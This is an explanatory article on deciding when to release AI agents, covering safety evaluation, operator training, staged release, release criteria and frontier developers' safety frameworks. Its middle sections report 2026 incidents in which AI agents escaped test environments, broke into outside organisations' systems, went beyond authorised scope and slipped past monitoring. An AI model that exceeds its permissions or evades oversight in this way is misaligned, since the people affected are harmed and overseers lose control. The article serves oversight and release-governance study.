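# When to release an AI agent: safety evaluation, operator training and the order of deployment

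## What it means to hold back an AI agent's release

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending messages, making payments, editing files or running code, whereas a chatbot only answers. Release means making an agent available to users outside the team that built it, and general release means making it available to all customers. Before general release, developers often use a model among their own staff or inside their own systems, which is called internal use. Holding back a release means setting a gate, a point that the system may not pass until it meets stated conditions.

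For an agent that people supervise, most of the conditions for release concern safety evaluation and operator training. Safety evaluation tests what the agent can do, what it tends to do and whether its safeguards hold. In operator training, the people who direct or supervise the agent in use (its operators) receive instruction, practise under supervision and then pass a competence check. Both take time, so an organisation that has built or bought an agent has to decide how much of each to finish before anybody relies on it.

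### Why an agent's errors differ from a chatbot's

If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund rule, somebody still has to act on it before any money moves, and may notice the mistake first. An agent with access to the payment system can send the money itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act directly on connected systems as the important difference from earlier generative AI. Some products require a person to approve certain actions first. OpenAI's personal agent Dots works in the background on its own cloud computer and can use websites, email and calendars, but it needs the user's confirmation for important actions such as purchases, according to The Geek's *OpenAI открыла доступ к персональному ИИ-агенту Dots подписчикам ChatGPT Plus*.

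Errors also accumulate over a long task. Suppose an agent needs ten steps and gets each step right 99 times in 100. If the steps fail independently, the chance of a faultless run is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, so roughly one task in ten contains a mistake. Over fifty steps the chance drops to about 0.61. Real steps are not independent. An agent may notice a mistake and fix it, or it may open the wrong customer's record at step two and carry out the other eight steps correctly on the wrong account. With a chatbot, the user tends to keep an error from carrying forward by reading each answer before asking the next question.

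An agent can also take actions that nobody can undo. If it gives a stranger someone's home address, the company cannot make the stranger forget it, though it could restore a deleted file from a backup. Harm can also occur before release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside organisations in 2026 by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, several of which happened during cybersecurity tests.

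### An invented case: the refund agent

This example and its figures are invented. A retailer has bought an agent to handle refunds. At full use, the agent would handle 10,000 cases a week, supervised by 50 staff. In each case, it reads the customer's message, finds the order, checks the refund rules, pays or declines the refund, and replies. A serious error means sending a refund to the wrong person or disclosing customer data, neither of which the retailer can undo. Refusing a valid refund loses goodwill, but it doesn't count as serious because staff can correct it the next day.

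Fifty people sharing 10,000 cases would have 200 each. If they checked every case and did nothing else in a 40-hour week, they would have 12 minutes per case. The retailer will presumably want them to check only some cases, so much will depend on which ones they open and what they notice.

A little algebra separates the jobs of evaluation and training. Call *r* the share of cases in which the agent would make a serious error, and *c* the share of those errors that operators stop before any money or data leaves the company. The number that get through each week is

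10,000 × *r* × (1 − *c*).

If *r* is one in a thousand and *c* is one half, five serious errors a week reach customers. Safety evaluation helps the retailer estimate *r* under test conditions and find faults to fix, such as a customer being able to persuade the agent to pay a different account. Operator training is meant to improve *c*, because an untrained supervisor may approve whatever the agent proposes, overlook a name that does not match the order, or not know how to stop the payments.

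In practice, a strong result on one side can make up for a weak one on the other only within limits, even though the formula seems to allow it. Operators who look at a case only after the agent has paid the refund have a *c* of zero for misdirected refunds, however well the retailer has trained them. And an agent with an excellent test result will still meet customers unlike any in the test.

### Four orders of evaluation, training and release

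The retailer could finish all safety evaluation and operator training before anyone uses the agent. No customer would then deal with an untested agent or an unprepared supervisor, and the retailer would find the agent's faults while they are still cheap to fix. Bengio and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which is a fair argument for applying them early. But for each week of delay, staff handle 10,000 cases the old way. The retailer also couldn't be certain of the agent's reliability after finishing this work, since Bengio and colleagues say agents still need research on better benchmarks to close the gap between measured and real-world reliability.

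Staged release gives the agent to larger groups, or adds functions, in steps, and each step depends on the results of the last. The retailer might begin with 200 cases a week, one operator's share. If the agent makes one serious error per thousand cases and nobody catches any, that means about one error every five weeks, compared with ten a week in full use. However, a one-month trial could easily miss a fault that rare. The first group may also fail to reveal some problems. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that staged release may not bring out every use of a model, and that auditors may fear losing their early access if they share unflattering outputs.

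In an early release with a follow-up obligation, the organisation puts the agent into use before finishing all the evaluation and training, and must complete the rest by a set date or face a set consequence. For example, the agent stops making payments on 1 March unless all 50 operators have passed their check. Customers benefit sooner, and real cases expose faults that no tester thought of. OpenAI gives these reasons as part of its case for what it calls iterative deployment. But customers also bear the risk until the work is finished. Once staff rely on the agent, whoever has to switch it off over an unfinished training course will face strong pressure to postpone the date.

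Releasing an agent without conditions is the quickest order of deployment, and it is sensible for some agents. An agent that sorts incoming mail into folders hardly justifies a month of tests, because anyone can drag a message back. Unconditional release makes little sense for an agent that pays out money. Nobody has decided in advance what would count as failure, so the retailer learns of serious errors from customer complaints, and a person who receives someone else's refund will probably not report it.

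An organisation can mix these orders, because evaluation and training don't have to finish at the same time. The retailer might complete the evaluation, train ten of its operators, and release the agent for only 2,000 cases a week, the number those ten can supervise at the planned load. It would also set a date by which the other forty must qualify.

### GPT-2 and the changing sense of "staged release"

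The best-known early case of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that took no actions. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could write coherent paragraphs on a topic of the user's choosing. In *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model for fear that people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment, and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought it a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

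Larger versions followed over nine months. The size of a model is its number of parameters, the numerical values that it learns in training.

| Parameters | Released | What OpenAI provided alongside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | February 2019 | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| 355 million | May 2019 | A set of outputs from all four sizes; access to the two larger models for selected partners |
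| 774 million | August 2019 | A first report on the process; a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | An updated report; a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

These sizes come from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process. The company had first given the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the final release to 5 November.

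OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in its May update to describe the gradual release of a family of models. It wanted people to have time to assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and judge the effects of each stage before the next. Solaiman and colleagues add a more practical aim, to let findings from the smaller models guide what the company did with the larger ones.

Some of what OpenAI learnt was alarming. In August it reported research from Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies later showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. But by November, readers gave text from the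 full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse.

That last finding is weaker than it may seem. Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums and acknowledged that well-resourced groups such as state agencies are much harder to observe. The full model was also not yet public, so a lack of misuse up to November was only limited evidence of what would happen later.

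In August OpenAI estimated that a working detector of synthetic text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI said this was too low for the detector to work alone, but released the model anyway, so detection was plainly not a condition of release. One reason to release it was that withholding the model protected less each month. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had since released larger models. OpenAI had also said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plan, but it didn't say how bad either would have to be. By the definition given above, the gate for GPT-2's release was therefore rather loose.

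Each stage was also irreversible, because OpenAI was publishing the model's weights, the file of learned parameters, and anyone with a copy can run the model whatever the developer later decides. Most leading developers now keep the weights and let customers use the model on the developer's servers, so the term "staged release" has broadened. The undated forum post *Staged release* lists what it can now cover: a weaker version before the full one, a few users before the rest, or limited functions at first, for instance without plugins or fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data). A developer can withdraw this kind of access as long as the weights haven't leaked. Stability AI tried a hosted release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, planning to publish the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*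 (2023).

The same work describes staged release as running over a predetermined amount of time. On such a schedule, the system moves to the next stage on the set date whether the results are good or bad. For an agent, staged release is useful in a stricter sense, where a bad result at one stage stops the next.

Even so, the forum post's author argues that staging adds almost nothing if a developer tests properly for dangerous abilities, leaves a safety margin and monitors use, but doubts that any developer yet does all of this very well. This argument concerns misuse by outsiders. The refund agent's stages have another purpose, which is to let operators learn on a handful of real cases before they face 200 a week.

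### Practice in early December 2026

By early December 2026 the leading developers were holding some models back while releasing others. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it improved the classifiers that screen for misuse. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that OpenAI, which had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, released GPT-6.2 in November to businesses and paying subscribers first. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, weekly frontier-model requests per active business user grew 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November.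 Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models feared executives would choose profits over safety.

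## Deciding which uses the gate covers, including testing and internal use

GPT-2 only wrote text, so controlling its publication let OpenAI control most of the ways it could hurt anyone. But an agent with working tools can harm outsiders while its developer is still training or testing it. An organisation therefore has to decide which uses need permission before it writes the conditions for passing its gate.

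### Five places for a gate

| A gate before | What it can catch | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Weak security around the model; training tasks that reward cheating | Delay to every later stage, with no finished model to examine |
| Testing with live tools | Test environments with an open route to real systems; tests that nobody watches | Engineering work and less realistic tests |
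| Internal use | Agents that exceed their instructions on the developer's own systems | Staff lose the model's help, and the developer sees less of its everyday behaviour |
| Access by outside testers | Testing partners with weaker containment than the developer's | Later, and perhaps fewer, independent checks |
| General release | Misuse by customers; faults in ordinary work | Lost revenue and later benefits for customers |

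An early gate covers more uses, but the people deciding whether to open it have less evidence. ABC Color's *Altman afirma que "sería poco aconsejable" sacar OpenAI a bolsa* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doesn't think developers should train models without a solid safety case, a written argument with evidence that they can keep the models under control. This would put the gate before training, when the model doesn't exist yet, so developers could probably argue only from smaller models and from the safeguards around the training.

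A retailer that buys an agent has no say over how the supplier trained it. The retailer's choices start with testing, when it has to decide whether to connect the trial copy to the real payment system.

### The breaches of July 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported a fully autonomous cyberattack in which the intruders reached some of its data and several accounts. According to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, OpenAI said a few days later that two of its own models were responsible, the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and another still in development. OpenAI had been testing copies of both for hacking ability in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and had deliberately made some of the tasks unsolvable. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face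 to look for data that would help them in the test.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. ABC Color reported that hundreds of agents were involved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 700.

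OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

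Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. But the earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it had reached a working system. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself that it was not, and its code ran on 15 real computers. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but cautions that three incidents are too few to show this.

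A gate at general release would not have prevented any of this, because the harm happened during tests. Sol had already passed its release gate, so sorting models into approved and unapproved ones would not have solved OpenAI's problem. Testing was also the stage with the fewest safeguards. Anthropic had left off the filters and monitoring that customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do without them. It believes those safeguards would have blocked the conduct.

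External testing led to similar problems even where internet access was intentional. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 actions beyond the authorised scope in 10 of 122 runs, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad*. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Its rate of about one run in 12 is not directly comparable with Anthropic's much lower rate, because AISI counted every out-of-scope action while Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations.

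### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI first responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the stopped jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward) on the latest models it meant to release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety.

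OpenAI's August pause did not cover all research or training, or any customer products, according to its *Pacing our model development*, though some headlines implied a broader pause. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, and restarted that run on 28 August.

OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on the largest training runs. For models at least as capable as Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools. For Astra, then unreleased, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff can't determine within 30 minutes whether the most serious kind of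 alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 20 September an internal OpenAI model in training found a gap in the company's restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about what to do.

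OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which by its own account put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). This second pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. By then OpenAI had added two independent barriers, either of which would have prevented the September incident. It had also set teams of agents to try to break out of their own restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

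The company itself judged these protections sufficient. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group, had found separate weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but as of 22 October the two groups had not verified the fixes.

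Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. By 31 August, both kinds of testing and most of the training had resumed, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some training environments remained paused pending human review, and others pending a new version of the software that detects escape attempts.

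Outside testers must now, by default, run tests in an isolated environment with no internet access, and someone must verify the isolation before every evaluation. Testers must also watch each run live and end it if the model goes out of scope. Anthropic now wants prompts to tell the model that it *should not* use the internet, rather than that it *cannot*. If a model is told it cannot use the internet and then finds a connection, it has a reason to doubt that anything around it is real.

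Anthropic had already tried a gate before training. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month, partly because staff were building them faster than anyone could vet them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and readmitted each only after somebody had fixed and re-certified it. The breaches came to light despite this. A gate won't stop much if reviewers can approve something on a hunch. Anthropic admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automatic warnings as false alarms, which let flawed environments stay in training.

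*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety rules. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler welcomed the summer's pauses but objected that they were ad hoc. He wants slowdowns that outsiders can predict and verify, and thinks serious preventive controls still seem to be missing. His complaint about predictability seems right, since both companies chose what to stop after something had gone wrong.

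### Anthropic's voluntary steps of November 2026

Anthropic's later steps were at least partly proactive. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described four of them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), an essay that also proposes legislation.

The earliest gate applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment (how far it behaves as its developer intends) and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company had also postponed full internal use of a frontier model, restricting its use while testing continued and staff strengthened the monitoring. The pause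 in general release of new frontier models is a separate measure, although Johnson applies the six-week figure to the public release.

The fourth step gates a single use. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to keep a new model from starting work immediately on its successor. Amodei calls it an experiment, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes.

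These limits still allow a good deal of work. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt from the 14 days. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports a footnote in which Amodei concedes that smaller-scale work will continue during the pretraining delay and recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it.

Critics mostly doubt that anyone could check Anthropic's claims. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original November date and the delay, and that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone who will log which jobs use a new model during the 14 days. In October, the company had also told investors about a pretraining delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

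A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wonders whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replies that somebody would blow the whistle if the pause were a sham. A third points to other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi makes the more basic objection that even the standard Anthropic wants others to copy is "woefully inadequate".

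The staff moves are decent evidence that the delay was real. The 14-day wait is less convincing, because whether it applies depends on the purpose of the work. Two researchers could run the same experiment on the same model, one to make it safer and the other to make it more capable, and Anthropic would have to decide which was exempt.

### Gating by permission

An ordinary organisation can avoid that difficulty by basing its gates on what the agent can do. For example, anyone with access can check an account's settings to see whether it can send payments. OpenAI did something similar in July, when it stopped the runs that could execute code or reach the internet and then reopened them one by one.

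The organisation starts by listing every tool, account and data source the agent can reach. It shouldn't trust the supplier's description, or its own, without checking. Anthropic and Irregular both believed their test environment was closed. Before each round of tests, somebody should try a forbidden action, such as a payment from the test account, and confirm that it fails.

For each permission, the organisation then writes down the worst plausible result and whether staff could undo it. A change in procedure sometimes makes an action reversible. For example, if approved refunds wait in a queue until the next morning, an operator can still cancel them.

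The same permission also carries different risks depending on whether the agent is working with invented customers, copies of real records or real customers waiting for a reply. An action that affects real people and that staff can't undo needs its own gate, whether the organisation calls it a test, a pilot or a launch. Moving mail between folders needs hardly any review, and if the organisation demands the same paperwork for both, staff will soon bypass it.

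A new tool or permission should count as a new release, even if the model hasn't changed. The new tests can focus on what the added permission allows, both alone and combined with the existing ones. For example, an agent can email customer records to a stranger only if it can both read the records and send email. Six permissions make 15 pairs, and a seventh adds six more, so refusing a permission the agent doesn't need takes less work than testing it.

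This method has two limits. An agent may misuse a permission it properly holds, for instance by paying the wrong customer, and only evaluation and supervision can reduce that risk. It may also gain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so the list of permissions is accurate only as long as the barriers around the agent hold.

### Three gates for the refund agent

For the retailer, reading, drafting and paying are separate permissions, and each gets a gate.

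With read-only access, the agent can open messages and orders and recommend decisions to staff, but it can't pay anyone or write to customers. The remaining danger is that customer data goes to the supplier's computers, where the retailer can't control who sees it. The retailer should settle what the supplier stores before connecting real records, and use invented ones until then.

With permission to draft, the agent also writes the reply and fills in the refund, but a person has to send both. Checking every case would take all 50 staff their full working week, and five serious errors a week would still get through, assuming as before that the agent makes one per thousand cases and operators catch half. The retailer could stop at this stage permanently, but it would save little more than the time staff spend typing.

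With permission to pay, the agent completes most cases alone. Suppose refunds and replies wait overnight, and operators open one case in five at random. They still catch half of the errors in the cases they open, so they stop one tenth of all serious errors and *c* falls to 0.1. The number that get through each week becomes

10,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.1) = 9.

Checking 2,000 cases at 12 minutes each takes 400 hours, or a week's work for ten people. With these invented figures, opening the third gate frees 40 people for other work but results in four additional serious errors a week. If the retailer can tell which cases are riskier, it can change that tradeoff by having operators open those first.

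The retailer can also let the agent refund only the card that the customer paid with. A customer then can't persuade the agent to pay a different account, although the agent may still open the wrong order. After a few months somebody will ask for an exception for customers whose cards have expired. This would let the agent choose where money goes, even though it will look like a small change to a form to the person asking. The retailer should put it through the paying gate again and have a person handle those refunds until it passes.

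## Writing the release criteria in advance

The retailer's paying gate can stop a risky change only if somebody has written down the conditions the agent must meet to pass it. These conditions are the release criteria, and each must be precise enough that the agent could clearly fail it. They should be written before the test results arrive, because afterwards everyone knows which pass mark would allow the launch.

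### Why the criteria come first

Suppose a team has promised to release its agent on 1 March, and in late February the agent scores 93% against a target that people remember as "about 95". Somebody will point out that several of the failed cases were unrealistic. This may well be true, but nobody will check whether any of the passed cases were unrealistic too.

Repeated testing can do similar damage. If a test wrongly passes an inadequate agent one time in 20, a team that reruns it up to ten times and launches on the first pass has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, chance of releasing that agent. The criteria should therefore fix the number of attempts as well as the score. A team may repair a fault and test again, but it needs new test cases because the repair may work only on the old ones.

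Anthropic's experience is an argument against specifying tests in advance. The company stopped doing so in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Since then it has required a positive argument that a model is far enough below each capability threshold, the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that predefined tests may miss new risks or prove too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A requirement to test every three months had also pushed teams to test more often but less thoroughly. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it finished one round three days late because staff were improving the tests.

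These are good reasons to let the tests change, but they don't justify leaving the acceptable level of harm undecided. An organisation can fix that level early and still adopt a better test later, as long as it records the change before running the new test on the agent awaiting release.

### What a usable criterion contains

"The agent must handle refunds accurately" is useless as a criterion because nobody could tell when the agent had failed it. The retailer first has to name the harm, here a serious error, and then choose a measure, such as serious errors per test case. An overall accuracy score would be a poor measure because it could count a misdirected refund the same as a clumsy reply.

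The pass mark should follow from the amount of harm the retailer will accept. Suppose its staff make ten serious errors a week without the agent, and the retailer decides that the agent must do no worse. Operators stop one tenth of serious errors at the paying gate, so the agent's error rate *r* has to satisfy

10,000 × *r* × 0.9 ≤ 10.

This gives a maximum of one error in 900 cases. The retailer might round it to one in 1,000, which would keep the total at ten errors a week even if the operators caught none of them. Matching the human rate is an imperfect standard, though, because ten staff errors are likely to be scattered, whereas an agent with a single fault could repeat it on hundreds of cases in a morning.

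A test result is only an estimate, so the criterion also needs a margin for uncertainty. The retailer can require the whole 95% confidence interval (the range of error rates reasonably consistent with the results) to lie below one in 1,000, which takes thousands of test cases. It should name one person to sign off, preferably someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. It also has to decide what happens if the interval includes both passing and failing error rates, since the agent has then neither clearly passed nor clearly failed.

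### A gate with three outcomes

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a formula for a gate that allows for inconclusive results. The gate is meant for agents that can behave differently each time they receive the same task, so testers run every scenario many times. A scenario passes if the whole confidence interval for the agent's success rate is at or above the pass mark, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive.

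In his example, the pass mark is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, however many are done. After 50 runs the interval is about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive, and it is still inconclusive after 100. The lower end of the interval is above 85% only after 200 runs.

The gate combines the results of all the scenarios into a verdict *V*. One failed scenario makes *V* a fail, and *V* is a pass only if every scenario passes. The gate also uses a coverage score *C*, between 0 and 1, for how much of the agent's possible behaviour the tests exercised. With *m* as the minimum coverage, which the team chooses beforehand, the decision *G* is:

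- *G* = deploy, if *V* = pass and *C* ≥ *m*
- *G* = block, if *V* = fail
- *G* = refer to a person, if *V* = inconclusive or *C* < *m*

The team releases the agent if it passes every scenario and the tests cover enough of what it can do. A clear failure blocks release. If the results are uncertain or the tests too narrow, a person decides. An agent that fails a narrow set of tests meets the conditions for both blocking and human review, and the sensible reading of the criteria is that the failure blocks release.

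Bhardwaj calculates *C* as the geometric mean of five scores, one each for the tools the agent used, the paths it took through the task, the situations it reached, the extreme inputs it handled and the underlying models it ran on. If any score is zero, *C* is zero, so a team can't make up for ignoring one area entirely by scoring well on the others. But tests can score well and still miss something serious. An agent with ten tools gets 0.9 for tool coverage if the tests use nine of them, even if the untested one is the tool that sends money.

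He sends inconclusive results to a person because teams may prefer human oversight to blocking every uncertain release. His software can also treat them as warnings instead of failures. This seems fine for an agent that sorts support tickets. For payments, the retailer should keep the agent out unless the person who signs gives written reasons for letting it in. Otherwise, people under deadline pressure will soon approve uncertain releases by default.

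Bhardwaj's full procedure also compares a new version with an old one to see whether the agent has got worse. This comparison doesn't help with a first release, and a bad agent could later pass by being no worse than its predecessor. For routine checks he recommends at most 30 runs per scenario, which is enough to detect a fall of about 15 percentage points in the success rate, but the retailer is looking for errors that occur once in 1,000 cases.

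### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google require

The leading developers' frameworks cover far worse harms than lost refunds, such as help with making biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026.

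| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What must be ready | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release of a model with "High" capability; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | Continued protections against chemical and biological misuse; a published risk analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable | An assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external release; a safety case if it has reached a critical level |
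| Who decides | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate governance function" inside the company |
| What lets the company proceed anyway | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | A judgement that the benefits justify the risks, which may rest partly on rivals' models | Similar public models with weaker safeguards; small releases to trusted testers may also skip the assessment |

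All three companies let their rivals' conduct affect their own decisions. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model protects few people if an equally dangerous one is already public. But each company could then point to the rival with the weakest safeguards, and standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a rule. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

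The frameworks are also vague about how sure a company has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify a level of assurance for its safeguards. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, but it adds a margin by setting "alert thresholds" meant to warn staff before a model reaches a critical level. It doesn't name an official who signs, and the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds its new governance section thin. Anthropic does name two officers who make the final decision.

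Anthropic has also had inconclusive results. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work, as it had promised to do for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to treat a doubtful result, because the extra work no longer depends on settling whether the model crossed the threshold.

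Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August, after its model Astra neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The new rules may turn out stricter. Still, a company that changes its criteria while a model is close to them should publish both versions and say which one it applied.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

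Anthropic used to have a firmer rule. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards each level of capability required, and that the company promised to pause development if it couldn't provide them in time. All the policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* included conditions for halting development and deployment.

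Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. It argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

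Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which can fully replace its own researchers at competitive cost or have dramatically accelerated AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

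Critics object to the loss of a firm barrier. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable itself, though he credits it for saying so openly rather than quietly breaking its word later. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests why some people felt misled after treating the pledge as a reason to trust Anthropic with more capable models.

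Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable up to a point, because a pause by one company might achieve little or even do harm. But a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before anything had tested it. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it voluntarily paused. Outsiders can welcome that pause, but they can no longer cite a rule that requires Anthropic to pause again.

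### The safety case as a criterion

Anthropic now asks for strong arguments instead of fixed lists of controls, which it came to see as too rigid for future models. A safety case is a more formal version of the same idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a given context of use and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases in decisions about developing AI systems as well as deploying them.

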